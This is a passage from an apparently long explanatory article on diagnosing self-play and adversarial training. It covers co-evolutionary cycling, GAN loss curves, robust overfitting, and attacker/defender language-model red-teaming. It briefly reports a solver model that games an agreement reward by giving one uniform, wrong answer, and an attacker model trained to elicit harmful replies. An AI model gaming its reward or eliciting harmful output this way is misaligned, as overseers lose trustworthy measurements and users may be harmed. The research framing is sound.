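In a symmetric game, the average reward stays at zero whatever the players do. Here, the success rate stays near half only if the setter adjusts the difficulty quickly enough. The rate will climb if the setter runs out of harder tasks and fall if it makes tasks harder too quickly. A steady rate near 50 percent is therefore slightly more informative than a flat win rate in self-play, because it shows that the setter is still matching task difficulty to the solver's ability.

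A 50 percent success rate does not show that the solver is learning, because the setter can also reach it with tasks that have no stable answer. If the task is to predict a program that prints one of two numbers at random, the solver would be right about half the time however long it trained. Systems without an answer key also have to estimate success from how often the solver's answers agree, and those answers can agree and still be wrong.

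### When the training reward and accuracy come apart

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied how this kind of training goes wrong. One model, again Qwen3-4B-Base, played both setter and solver. The setter wrote a short Python program and an input, and the solver predicted what the program would print. The setter's reward was 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, so it was highest for tasks the solver always failed, not for tasks it solved half the time.

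The researchers also varied the solver's reward and a filter on the tasks. In some runs the solver was rewarded for giving the correct output. In others it wrote 16 answers to each task, and each answer's reward was the share of the 16 that agreed with it. The filter admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran without errors and printed the same output when run twice. When the filter was off, almost anything the setter wrote could enter.

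The table shows accuracy on separate test problems of the same kind. The untrained model scored about 14 percent.

| Solver's reward | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 71% | 0.2% and 0.6% |
| Agreement among its answers | 67% | 0.2% and 0.7% |

The two figures in each cell on the right come from runs that used different methods to score the setter. With the filter on, the model also improved on two other kinds of test, writing code and working out a program's input from its output. With the filter off, its scores on those tests collapsed too.

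When the solver was rewarded for agreement and the filter was off, the training reward rose while accuracy fell. Within about 200 steps, the solver gave the same answer nearly every time, which earned it close to the maximum reward of 1, and nearly all its answers were wrong. Once all 16 answers match, they earn the same reward and the gradient vanishes, so the flat reward in this case did mean that optimization had stopped, though the model could no longer do the task.

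The runs with a reward for correct outputs failed for a different reason. The training pool filled with programs whose output depended on chance or on details of the computer, so there was often no single correct answer to learn. Pu and colleagues checked this explanation with a small artificial language in which every program has exactly one output. Without the filter, the models rewarded for correct outputs scored 50 and 58 percent, close to the untrained level of 53 percent, while those rewarded for agreement fell to 38 and 18 percent. With the filter, models scored between 60 and 63 percent. Each score comes from 150 test problems and has a standard error of about 4 points, so the drop under the agreement reward is clear, but the improvement with the filter is less certain.

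Pu and colleagues next let through a fixed share of the programs that had failed the filter's check. The solver earned its reward for agreement in all these runs. When 5 percent of the failed programs were let through, the gap between the training reward and the share of correct answers in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the test problems only fell from 67.4 to 66.8 percent. Test accuracy was still 65.1 percent when 20 percent were let through, but it was 0.4 percent when 40 percent were. The training gap therefore revealed the problem at a much lower share than the test scores did. Measuring the gap requires the correct answers, which a system that relies on agreement may not have.

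An average over several kinds of test was slower to show the damage. At a leak of 40 percent, the model had lost almost all its ability on the task it was training for. The average was still 32.9 percent, slightly above its starting value of 31.3 percent, because the easier and less closely related tests made up for the loss. With a strict filter, the average reached 61.9 percent.

In another run, the researchers trained with the strict filter for 150 steps and then introduced a 5 percent leak. The model kept up with the strict-filter run until step 400, but at step 450 it scored 42.0 percent, compared with 67.4 percent for the strict-filter run. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result that a 5 percent leak from the start did almost no harm. Chance differences between runs may partly explain the discrepancy, and the exact leak at which training fails is probably uncertain.

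Training with a strict filter also reached a limit. In the run that rewarded correct outputs, the model improved quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly until about step 440 while it reused old tasks, and then stagnated. In another strict-filter run, fewer than 1 percent of the setter's late outputs entered the training pool. Pu and colleagues conclude that the setter had a limited ability to invent new problems. Tasks from outside might have let the solver keep improving, as a broader pool of opponents did in badminton.

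### What the comparisons can establish

A single run with a flat win rate and a clear rise on an outside test is enough to refute the claim that a flat win rate means training has stopped. The test must stay the same throughout the run, but the run doesn't need a comparison group. The self-play runs in poker and Big 2 both used such a test.

It is much harder to show that self-play works better than training against some other opponent. The opponent affects how many valid games the agent completes, how many decisions it learns from and how soon it wins its first game. Each of these can change the final score even if self-play has no special advantage. Giving every agent the same number of training steps doesn't solve the problem, because an agent learns very little from a step in which it loses every game.

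Reasoning benchmarks add another confound, because scores depend on how a model writes as well as on what it can work out. Li and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-4B-Base on game records with the reasoning removed. The model learned to answer immediately, and its average over the 13 benchmarks fell from 45.5 to 28.8. If a change in writing habits can lower scores this much, some of the gains from self-play may come from a habit of reasoning at greater length rather than from better strategy.

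Reporting the best checkpoint can also exaggerate a gain. Li and colleagues tested each self-play run at seven points and seem to have reported the highest score. If each test had a random error of half a point, the best of seven scores for a model that had not changed would be about 0.7 points too high on average. That is more than the smallest gain they report, 0.3 points for one of their four models. The concern is weaker for Qwen3-4B-Base with the combined estimate, which scored above its starting point at every checkpoint.

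A better version of the poker experiment would train each model on the same number of its own decisions and repeat every condition with several seeds. It would choose in advance which checkpoints to test, and test them on reasoning problems and in poker games against opponents that none of the models had faced in training. The poker games would show whether the model trained against Gemini had learned to play poker or only to beat Gemini.

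## Cases where the win rate was flat and nothing improved

Agents with a flat win rate can also fail to improve. Researchers who simulate evolution ran into this problem in the 1990s and call it the Red Queen effect.

### The Red Queen effect

In competitive co-evolution, two populations of programs, such as simulated predators and prey, evolve against each other. In each generation, the programs that score best against the current opponents produce slightly altered copies of themselves, which replace weaker programs. This score, called fitness, depends on the current opponents, just as the win rate does in self-play.

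In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the Red Queen has to keep running to stay in the same place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed the image in 1973 to explain why species within any given group seem to go extinct at a constant rate. As a species adapts, its competitors, predators and prey adapt too, so it gains no lasting advantage in survival.

In 1995, Cliff and Miller, who evolved neural networks to control pursuers and evaders, proposed a way to check for real progress. Their test saves the best individual of every generation, plays it against the saved opponents from its own and all earlier generations, and shows the results as a grid of shaded cells. If progress is steady, each individual beats old opponents by more than recent ones, and the grid shades smoothly from dark to light. If the populations are cycling through the same strategies, an individual beats recent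 opponents, loses to somewhat older ones and beats still older ones, which produces diagonal bands.

Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, explain why such a test is necessary. From relative fitness alone, an observer cannot tell whether a system is progressing, cycling or drifting at random, and they call plots of it over time "effectively meaningless". They also found that Cliff and Miller's test can be hard to read. They evolved populations to play rock-paper-scissors in three ways:

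- In the first experiment, each player was a set of three probabilities, one per move. The populations went through a full cycle about every 40 generations, and the grid showed diagonal bands.
- In the second, the players were small programs that reacted to the opponent's moves. The populations still cycled, but irregularly, and the grid became a patchwork that Cartlidge and Bullock compare to tartan.
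- In the third, the players reproduced at random, whatever their score. The grid was again a patchwork, although nothing was cycling.

Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 grids in published work. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress, ten were patchworks, and none had regular bands. These counts show that clear progress was far from guaranteed, but they don't give a failure rate, because a patchwork is ambiguous and researchers choose which runs to publish.

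### Predators and prey over 150,000 generations

Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, call cycling "the most common outcome" of earlier experiments but give no frequency. In their explanation of how it can arise, predators start with strategy A, which beats prey strategy B. The prey switch to C, which beats A, and the predators then switch to D, which beats C. If B beats D, the prey return to B and the predators return to A. Each switch improves a population's results against its current opponents, but after four switches both populations are back to their original strategies.

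They then compared ways of evolving simulated wheeled robots in a walled arena. Predators scored higher the sooner they caught the prey, and prey scored higher the longer they stayed free. The plain method scored every robot in a population of 80 against all 80 current opponents. A second method, which they call the generalist algorithm, evolved ten robots at a time against ten opponents and then tested them against all 80. It discarded robots that had improved against the ten but did poorly against the rest. Each method had five runs of 150,000 generations.

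With the generalist algorithm, the two populations' fitness against each other stayed fairly stable while both improved. Predators from the last generation scored about 0.25 against prey from the same generation but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Prey from the last generation scored about 0.75 against predators from the same generation and 0.9 against those from generation 10,000.

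With the plain method, later robots did not do significantly better against old opponents than against current ones. Simione and Nolfi found no progress in the 140,000 generations after the first 10,000. They got the same result when they repeated the experiment with an obstacle in the arena.

With only five runs per method, a modest gain could have gone undetected. But the generalist robots also did clearly better against opponents from the plain runs than against those from their own runs, which supports the conclusion that the plain method had fallen behind.

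*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) compared four methods designed to avoid cycles, with ten runs of each. All four produced long-term progress, but only a new version of the generalist algorithm avoided periods when later robots did worse than earlier ones against the same opponents. The study did not include the plain method, so it provides little evidence of how often ordinary runs cycle.

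### Rock-paper-scissors, step by step

Self-play with a single policy can cycle in the same way. Suppose a learner plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, and its opponent is a copy of itself. A win is worth +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The average reward for each move is then

rock: s − p  paper: r − s  scissors: p − r

For example, rock wins when the copy plays scissors and loses when it plays paper. The learner's overall average is

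r(s − p) + p(r − s) + s(p − r) = 0,

because every term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The overall average is zero, so each move's average reward is also its advantage.

Suppose the learner starts by playing rock with probability 0.50 and paper and scissors with probability 0.25 each. Rock has an advantage of 0, paper +0.25 and scissors −0.25. A typical learning rule multiplies each probability by e^(η × advantage), where η is the step size, then rescales them to add up to 1. With η = 0.4, paper rises to 0.276, scissors falls to 0.226 and rock barely changes. The new version averages 0.0125 points per game against the old one. The opponent then becomes a copy of the new version, so the learner's average reward returns to zero.

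As paper becomes more common, scissors starts to do well. Once scissors is common, rock does well, and then paper again. The table shows one full cycle of the learner's play, assuming very small steps.

| Part of lap completed | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Move with the largest advantage | Reward against itself | Reward against the starting version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Paper, +0.25 | 0 | 0 |
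| One sixth | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.19 | Paper, +0.21 | 0 | +0.05 |
| One third | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Scissors, +0.25 | 0 | +0.06 |
| One half | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Scissors, +0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Two thirds | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Rock, +0.25 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Five sixths | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.40 | Rock, +0.21 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Full lap | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Paper, +0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The learner returns exactly to its starting point because the product r × p × s stays constant along its path. With very small steps, the probability of each move grows or shrinks at a percentage rate equal to that move's advantage. The three advantages always sum to zero, so the percentage changes cancel in the product. The product is about 0.031 at the start and about 0.037 at the equilibrium, where the learner plays each move a third of the time. The learner therefore circles the equilibrium and gets no closer from one lap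 to the next.

With larger steps, the product shrinks a little at each update and the learner spirals outwards. In *GARIP*, Savcı (2026) ran a version of this with two separate players for 5,000 steps. At the end, the players could together have gained 1.999 points per game, out of a possible 2, by switching to their best replies. They had started close to the best strategy and ended up playing almost as badly as possible. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) also reports that the simplest form of self-play circles the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors.

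The learner in the table always has a nonzero gradient, its policy changes with every update, and each version beats the one before. But after a full cycle, it is no stronger than it was at the start. In this case, the flat reward does reflect a lack of improvement, but not a vanished gradient.

Although no single version gets better, averaging the versions can produce a good player. Over a full cycle, the learner's average probability for each move is one third, which is the equilibrium. An older method called fictitious play uses this by training each new version against the average of all previous ones. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes that the amount an opponent can gain by exploiting the averaged policy then gradually falls to zero.

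Balduzzi and colleagues saw a similar difference in Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing coins between areas. Self-play did worst when they judged each method by the agents it produced, because it was represented only by its final agent. When they counted every agent from self-play training, it did slightly better than two of the three alternatives. In a second game, it came last even with all of its agents counted.

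### The same cycle in a neural network

Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, trained neural networks on ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors with PPO, the policy-gradient method that Patwa used for Big 2. The agent could see the moves from the last three rounds. The researchers saved the agent after each of 100 updates and played the saved versions against one another.

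One agent trained only against its current self. Each version won half its games against itself and usually beat the version just before it. Over longer intervals, almost all versions switched between winning and losing, so a later version was not reliably better than an earlier one.

Another agent trained against opponents drawn at random from its whole history, and most of its versions beat most earlier ones. A third agent drew opponents only from the more recent half of its history. It tended to beat versions from that half but lost to those just outside it, which suggests that it learned to beat particular opponents and forgot how once they left the pool.

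Hernandez and colleagues played only 30 games per pair, so each win rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. They also show only one run per method, which they describe as typical. The evidence for cycling comes from the pattern across thousands of pairs, which is much more reliable than any single win rate.

Rock-paper-scissors is close to a worst case for self-play. In a game such as Go, where skill matters much more, self-play can produce real progress even if some strategies form cycles. Even in StarCraft II, strong cycles were relatively rare among AlphaStar's main agents.

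### Telling improving, cycling and stopped agents apart

An agent that wins half its games against itself may be improving, cycling or no longer changing. It can stop changing because it has reached an equilibrium and has nothing left to gain, or because a training fault has removed the gradient. The first row of the next table gives the win rate on the training chart, and the other rows give the results each case would usually produce on three tests.

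| Measurement | Improving | Cycling | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the current copy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Win rate against frozen versions of several ages | Above 50%, and usually higher against older versions | Above 50% against some ages, below 50% against others | 50% against every version saved since it stopped |
| Change in the policy per update | Clearly above zero | Clearly above zero | Close to zero |
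| New learner trained against a frozen copy | Finds later copies harder to beat | Can beat every copy | Cannot beat the copy if it is at an equilibrium, but may if training is stuck |

The tests work best together, because each has blind spots.

#### Frozen versions of several ages

Testing against frozen versions is the most direct way to detect a cycle, but testing against versions of only one age is not enough. In the table of the lap, the learner beats a version that is a sixth or a third of a lap old, draws with one that is half a lap old, and loses to one that is two thirds of a lap old. A developer who recorded only its results against a version a sixth of a lap old would see a small, steady lead for as long as training continued. Such a lead means steady progress in the Elo model, but in a cyclic game it can continue forever without any progress. Nobody knows the length of a lap in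 advance, so it makes sense to test against versions with a wide range of ages.

The test also needs enough games. The table's largest reward against the starting version is 0.0625 points per game, and distinguishing that from zero takes about 670 games by the formula used earlier for win rates.

Testing every version against every other soon takes a lot of computation. With 500 generations in each of two populations, a full grid has 250,000 pairings. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, used only every tenth generation, which divided the number of pairings by 100 and still showed the long-term trends. A coarser grid can miss a cycle shorter than the gap between saved versions.

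Stanley and Miikkulainen's dominance tournament needs even less computation. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) describes it as a way to distinguish real progress from switching between alternative strategies. The tournament keeps a list of dominant players and adds a new one only if it beats everyone already on the list. Suppose an agent switches from always playing rock to always playing paper and then always playing scissors. Paper joins rock on the list because it beats rock. Scissors beats paper but loses to rock, so it does not join, and the list stays at two players however many times the agent repeats the cycle. Miconi and Channon point out that the method discards a lot of information about the run.

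Even an agent that beats all its ancestors may not be strong in general. Miconi and Channon describe an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano in which some robots evolved against all previous champions and others only against recent ones. The first group progressed more steadily but less far. It was better at beating its own ancestors, but in some circumstances it lost to the second group.

Opponents from separate training runs partly solve this problem, because they may use strategies the agent has never faced. Nolfi and Pagliuca tested their robots this way. Two of their generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 best prey evolved by the other methods.

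No finite set of opponents can rule out a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues note that an agent that seems beaten may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. In a pool of only rock and paper, for example, paper looks like the better strategy until someone adds scissors.

#### The size of the policy change

A developer can measure how much an update changes the policy by comparing the agent's move probabilities on a fixed set of positions before and after the update. This is more informative than measuring the change in the network's parameters, since many parameter changes have little effect on play. If the probabilities stay almost the same over thousands of updates, the agent has probably stopped learning.

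Small changes per update are harder to interpret. With a low learning rate, tiny changes can add up to a large one over a long run, as with the gains of 0.05 Elo points per round in the earlier example. It also helps to compare versions that are far apart. In a regular cycle, the difference from an old version grows for half the cycle and then shrinks.

A large change in the policy does not show that the agent improved, because cycling and random drift can also change it. Noise in the gradient can cause drift even when the agent is already at an equilibrium. Drift may bring the agent back to an old strategy by chance, but in no regular order. Cartlidge and Bullock could tell drift from cycling by recording when each population mostly played a particular move. That was easy in rock-paper-scissors, but in a complex game researchers would first have to work out which behaviours to track.

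#### A new learner against a frozen copy

The third test measures how much an opponent could gain by learning to beat this particular agent. Game theorists call that gain exploitability. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the most each player could gain by changing only its own policy, averaged over all players. In a symmetric zero-sum game with the same agent θ on both sides, this becomes

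exploitability of θ = max over φ of f(φ, θ),

where f is the expected reward of the first agent against the second, as before. It is zero only if no opponent can beat θ on average, which means that θ against its own copy is an equilibrium. For the rock-paper-scissors learner, it stays between about 0.13 and 0.27 points per game throughout the lap, although the learner's reward against itself is always zero.

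Nobody can check every possible opponent in a large game, so researchers freeze the agent and train a new learner against it, much as AlphaStar's main exploiters trained against its main agents. Savcı did this with board games, using eight runs per method. After plain self-play, the new learner's win rate against the frozen agent changed as follows during training.

| Game | Early in training | Later in training |
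|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 90% | 82% |
| Othello | 97% | 93% |
| Animal Shogi | 52% | 28% |
| Hex | 93% | 93% |

The agent became steadily harder to beat in Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess, but remained easy to beat in Connect Four and Othello. Those two games were not too hard for the network, because methods that kept the policy close to its past versions reduced the new learner's win rate to about 43 percent in Connect Four and 55 percent in Othello.

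Savcı attributes the failure of plain self-play in these two games to cycling. The win rates fit this explanation, but an agent that was stuck on a weak policy would also stay easy to beat. Matches between versions of different ages would help distinguish the two explanations.

The test also could not tell the methods apart in Hex, which Savcı attributes to the game being too hard for this kind of network without search. Every method Savcı tried, including those that worked in Connect Four, produced agents that lost about 90 percent of their games to the new learner.

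A new learner can also fail to find a weakness that exists, so its result is only a lower limit on exploitability. That limit may be far below the true value if the learner has little training time or gets stuck itself. A frozen Go program that beats every new learner trained for a day might lose to one trained for a month.

A win by the new learner doesn't by itself show that the agent has stopped improving. One of Nolfi and Pagliuca's generalist predators was effective against most prey, but one prey robot made the predator spin harmlessly on the spot by moving back and forth. A learner trained against that predator could score well by finding the same trick, even if the predator had been getting better against nearly all other prey. A developer would therefore have to repeat the test on several saved versions of the agent and play those versions against a varied set of opponents.

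## Adversarial training of image generators, classifiers and language models

Adversarial training means training a model against a second model or attack procedure that adapts to it. As in self-play, a model can improve without its score rising. But the two sides usually have different tasks, so symmetry does not keep the average reward at zero, and the score can settle at almost any level.

### Generative adversarial networks

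A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator takes an image x and outputs D(x), the probability that x came from the training data. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the following value, and the generator to lower it:

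V = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated images

V can't exceed zero, the value it would reach if the discriminator gave every real image a probability of 1 and every generated image a probability of 0.

To find the best discriminator for a given generator, take a single image x. Let p be its probability among real images and q its probability among generated ones. The image contributes p log D + q log(1 − D) to V. This is greatest where its derivative with respect to D is zero, which means p/D = q/(1 − D), and so

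D = p / (p + q).

If an image is three times as likely to be real as generated, the best answer is 0.75. A perfect generator produces every image exactly as often as it occurs in the real data. Then p equals q everywhere, the best discriminator answers ½ for every image, and

V = log ½ + log ½ = −log 4 ≈ −1.39.

Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the best discriminator reaches a value of at least −log 4 against any generator. Against an imperfect generator, it reaches −log 4 + 2·JSD, where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the distributions of real and generated images differ. JSD runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to log 2, or about 0.69, when they don't overlap.

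A GAN has finished training successfully when its discriminator outputs ½ for every input, but only if the discriminator is the best possible one. The fifty percent win rate in self-play, by contrast, holds from the start of training.

A weak discriminator can produce the same result. If it outputs ½ for every image, V is −log 4 even when the generator produces pure noise. *GANetic Loss for Generative Adversarial Networks with a Focus on Medical Applications* (2024) warns that a discriminator unable to distinguish real images from generated ones cannot guide the generator's improvement. It recommends interpreting the discriminator's accuracy only alongside a separate measure of image quality.

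### Why the losses can stay level while the images improve

During training, the discriminator is usually worse than the best possible one, so V underestimates how far the generator's distribution is from the data. Suppose that JSD is 0.50 early in training. The best discriminator would reach V = −0.39, but the current one has learned little and reaches only −1.00. Later, the generator has reduced JSD to 0.19 and the discriminator has become almost perfect. V is again about −1.00, even though both networks have improved a great deal.

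In *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018) explain the uninformative curves in much the same way, writing that the two players "can undo each other's progress".

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) reports the problem in GANs trained on photographs of bedrooms. The paper plots ½V + log 2, which estimates JSD from below. With a standard convolutional generator, the estimate stayed level or rose while the images got better. It was often close to its maximum of 0.69 because the discriminator could identify nearly every generated image. This happened both when the images were recognisable and when the generator had collapsed to a single meaningless picture.

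Researchers therefore measure image quality separately, most often with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They pass real and generated images through a fixed network that was trained to recognise objects, and record the activity of one of its hidden layers. *Coevolution of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) gives the formula as

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½).

Here μ_r and μ_g are the average activities for real and generated images, and Σ_r and Σ_g are the covariances, which describe how the activities vary together. Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower FID is better. Neither the recognition network nor the real images change during training, so FID is an outside measure. The same paper describes an attempt to breed GANs by keeping the best generators in each generation. The researchers first selected generators by their loss, but the loss was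 too unstable, so they switched to FID.

In *Early Stopping Criteria for Training Generative Adversarial Networks in Biomedical Imaging*, Saad, Rehmani and O'Reilly (2024) trained a small GAN on 2,893 chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, recording the losses and calculating the FID every 50 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data). The generator's loss settled near 1 and the discriminator's near 0.5. The FID was best at epoch 350 and did not improve over the next 200 epochs, but this turning point was not visible in the losses.

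In another run, with larger training steps, the losses were just as steady, but Saad and colleagues saw no improvement. The generator's loss stayed between 0.775 and 0.8, and the discriminator's between 0.6 and 0.625. The generator's loss in these runs was the average of −log D(x) over its images, which is 0.69 at the theoretical end point, where the discriminator always outputs ½. By this measure, the failed run was closer to the end point than the successful one.

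The study used one set of X-rays and only 100 images to compute each FID, and the researchers seem to have judged the failed run by its losses and the look of its images. The results are therefore weak evidence about which loss values are healthy, but they do show that losses can be steady in both successful and failed runs.

### Training a new discriminator against a frozen generator

Grnarova and colleagues proposed a test much like training a new learner against a frozen game-playing agent. They freeze the generator, train a discriminator against it for a fixed number of steps, and record the value it reaches. They also freeze the discriminator and train a generator against it. The difference between the two results is the duality gap:

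gap = (V with the best new discriminator) − (V with the best new generator).

This is twice the exploitability defined in the previous section, so it is zero at a Nash equilibrium.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the value reached by the new discriminator had a correlation of between 0.85 and 0.94 with FID for the four kinds of GAN tested. Their final versions had FIDs of 22.3, 23.5, 28.7 and 72.2 and values of −1.31, −1.30, −1.07 and −0.20, so the order was the same on both measures, where lower is better.

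The duality gap was less reliable. Its correlation with FID was at least 0.87 for three of the GANs but only 0.32 for the fourth, which had no safeguard against instability. Grnarova and colleagues suggest that this GAN's generator may have been improving while its discriminator got worse.

The gap can also be flat when training has failed. When a GAN trained on handwritten digits collapsed to drawing a single digit, the gap was stable but well above zero, so a developer would have to check its level as well as its trend.

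*On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues, 2020) found that the way researchers estimate the gap limits what it can detect. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) attributes the problem to vanishing gradients, which may cause the newly trained opponent to miss an improvement that exists. It also points out that GANs do not always converge to a Nash equilibrium, especially on complex data, so a gap above zero does not necessarily mean the images are poor.

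### The Wasserstein loss

Arjovsky and colleagues changed the game so that the ordinary training loss would track image quality. They replaced JSD with the earth-mover (or Wasserstein) distance. If the two distributions are piles of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels.

Their simplest example has real data on one vertical line and generated data on another, parallel to it.

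| Distance between the lines | JSD | Earth-mover distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) stays at its maximum until the lines coincide, because they do not overlap before then. The generator therefore has no gradient to follow to move its line closer. The earth-mover distance falls steadily as the lines approach each other. Real photographs pose a similar problem for JSD, since they make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels and a generator's images may barely overlap with them.

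In a Wasserstein GAN, a network called the critic replaces the discriminator. It gives each image a score, which doesn't have to be a probability, and is trained to widen the gap between the average scores of real and generated images. The critic could do this just by multiplying all its scores, so the method limits how steeply the score can change between similar images. Under that limit, the best critic's gap equals the earth-mover distance, up to a constant factor.

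The critic also gets five updates for each generator update. This keeps it close to the best possible critic, so the loss depends mainly on the generator. An ordinary GAN cannot do this, because a nearly perfect discriminator leaves the generator with almost no gradient.

In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiments, the loss fell as the images improved for two kinds of generator. A third run failed because the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was too high. In that run the loss and the images both stayed the same, so the flat loss did mean that the generator had stopped improving.

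The paper did not present its loss as a general measure of quality. The loss is scaled by a constant that depends on the critic's design, so losses from different critics are hard to compare, and a real critic only approximates the best one. The researchers also called their way of restricting the critic "clearly terrible". It kept all the critic's parameters between −0.01 and 0.01.

*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) introduced a better restriction and found that the loss still converged in training on the bedroom photographs. With only 1,000 images of digits, however, the critic began to memorise them. Its loss on those images and its loss on new ones moved apart, and the loss was no longer a reliable guide to image quality.

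### Adversarially trained classifiers

A tiny change to a photograph, too small for a person to notice, can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Developers can make a classifier more robust by training it on images that an attack procedure has altered in this way. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write the aim as

min over θ of Σ_i max over δ of ℓ(h_θ(x_i + δ), y_i).

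Here x_i is a training image, y_i is its correct label and h_θ is the classifier. The loss ℓ is large when the classifier is wrong, and δ is the alteration to the image. In the main experiments, δ could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

The attack procedure finds δ by following the classifier's gradient, and it repeats the search in each round of training because the classifier has changed. Suppose the classifier gets 50 of 100 altered images wrong. After an update, it gets only 44 of the same altered images wrong, but the procedure then finds new alterations that raise the number to 49. The training curve shows an improvement of one image, although the classifier fixed six of its earlier mistakes.

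This attacker searches from scratch each time under the same limits, whereas a discriminator learns. If the attacker always finds nearly the worst alteration, the training loss depends only on the classifier, much as the Wasserstein loss depends mainly on the generator. A falling loss is then good evidence that the classifier is becoming more robust on its training images.

Rice and colleagues found that robustness on new images can get worse as adversarial training continues, which they call robust overfitting. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate to a tenth after 100. The classifier got 43.2 percent of altered test images wrong shortly after the cut and 51.4 percent wrong by the end of training, although its loss on altered training images had kept falling. They saw the same pattern on other image datasets.

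| Images | Lowest error on altered test images | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The lowest errors are slightly too low, because the researchers chose them after seeing all the test results. The ImageNet figures also varied a good deal from epoch to epoch, and that experiment continued training an existing model under a tighter limit on alterations. But the direction of the results was the same throughout.

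An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the decline in robustness, because the error on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images fell slightly, from 13.9 to 13.4 percent, as robustness got worse. A stronger attack on the training images would not have revealed the decline either, because robust overfitting appears only on images the classifier has not seen. Rice and colleagues distinguish it from catastrophic overfitting, in which the classifier learns to resist only a weak attack, so that a stronger attack on the training images exposes the fault.

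The most effective remedy was early stopping. Ending training at the best epoch gave the basic method an error of 43.2 percent, about the same as the 43.4 percent reported for a more elaborate method. The researchers also tried several standard ways of preventing overfitting, but none consistently did better than early stopping.

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) treats training as a game between classifier and attacker, and attributes overfitting to the game going out of balance when the learning rate drops. Lowering the rate gradually did not prevent severe overfitting, which still set in after about 130 epochs.

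*How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) offers an account based on the randomness of training. Each update uses only a sample of the data, so the parameters jitter. A lower learning rate reduces the jitter, which explains the brief improvement. As training continues, the loss becomes more sensitive to small parameter changes, and eventually even the reduced jitter hurts performance on new images.

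Both accounts give the learning rate an important role, but robust overfitting doesn't require a sudden drop in the rate. On the house-number images, Rice and colleagues saw overfitting begin before the first cut. They suggest the rate in that experiment was already low enough at the start for this to happen.

### Attacker and defender language models

Developers test language models by red-teaming, or searching for prompts that make a model give harmful answers. Some now train an attacker model to write such prompts while a defender model learns to handle them. Self-RedTeam, first released in 2025, uses a single model for both roles. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

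The attacker receives a request, which may be harmful or harmless, and rewrites it. The defender sees only the rewritten request and replies. A separate model judges whether the request and the reply were harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender earns rewards for avoiding harmful replies, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker's reward for each outcome is the exact opposite. Both roles also earn small rewards for following the required format, and the attacker earns one for keeping the request's original intent.

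Apart from those extra rewards, the two roles' rewards add up to zero in every game. But attacking and defending are different tasks, so one role can earn more than the other even though a single network plays both.

The defender did poorly at first but improved steadily, and the share of its replies that the judge considered harmless settled near 100 percent. Liu, Jiang and colleagues had reason to expect a lopsided result, because the defender moves second and can always refuse, which they assume is never unsafe. If some request still led to a harmful reply, an attacker could send it every time, and the defender would do better by refusing, so the two policies would not be at an equilibrium. This argument shows that the judge would consider the defender safe at an equilibrium, but not that training will reach one.

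A defender would also win nearly 100 percent of the time if the attacker had become useless. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) warns that sharing one network between attacker and defender can lead the attacker to refuse to write harmful requests at all. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker's requests remained varied throughout training, which is some evidence against that explanation.

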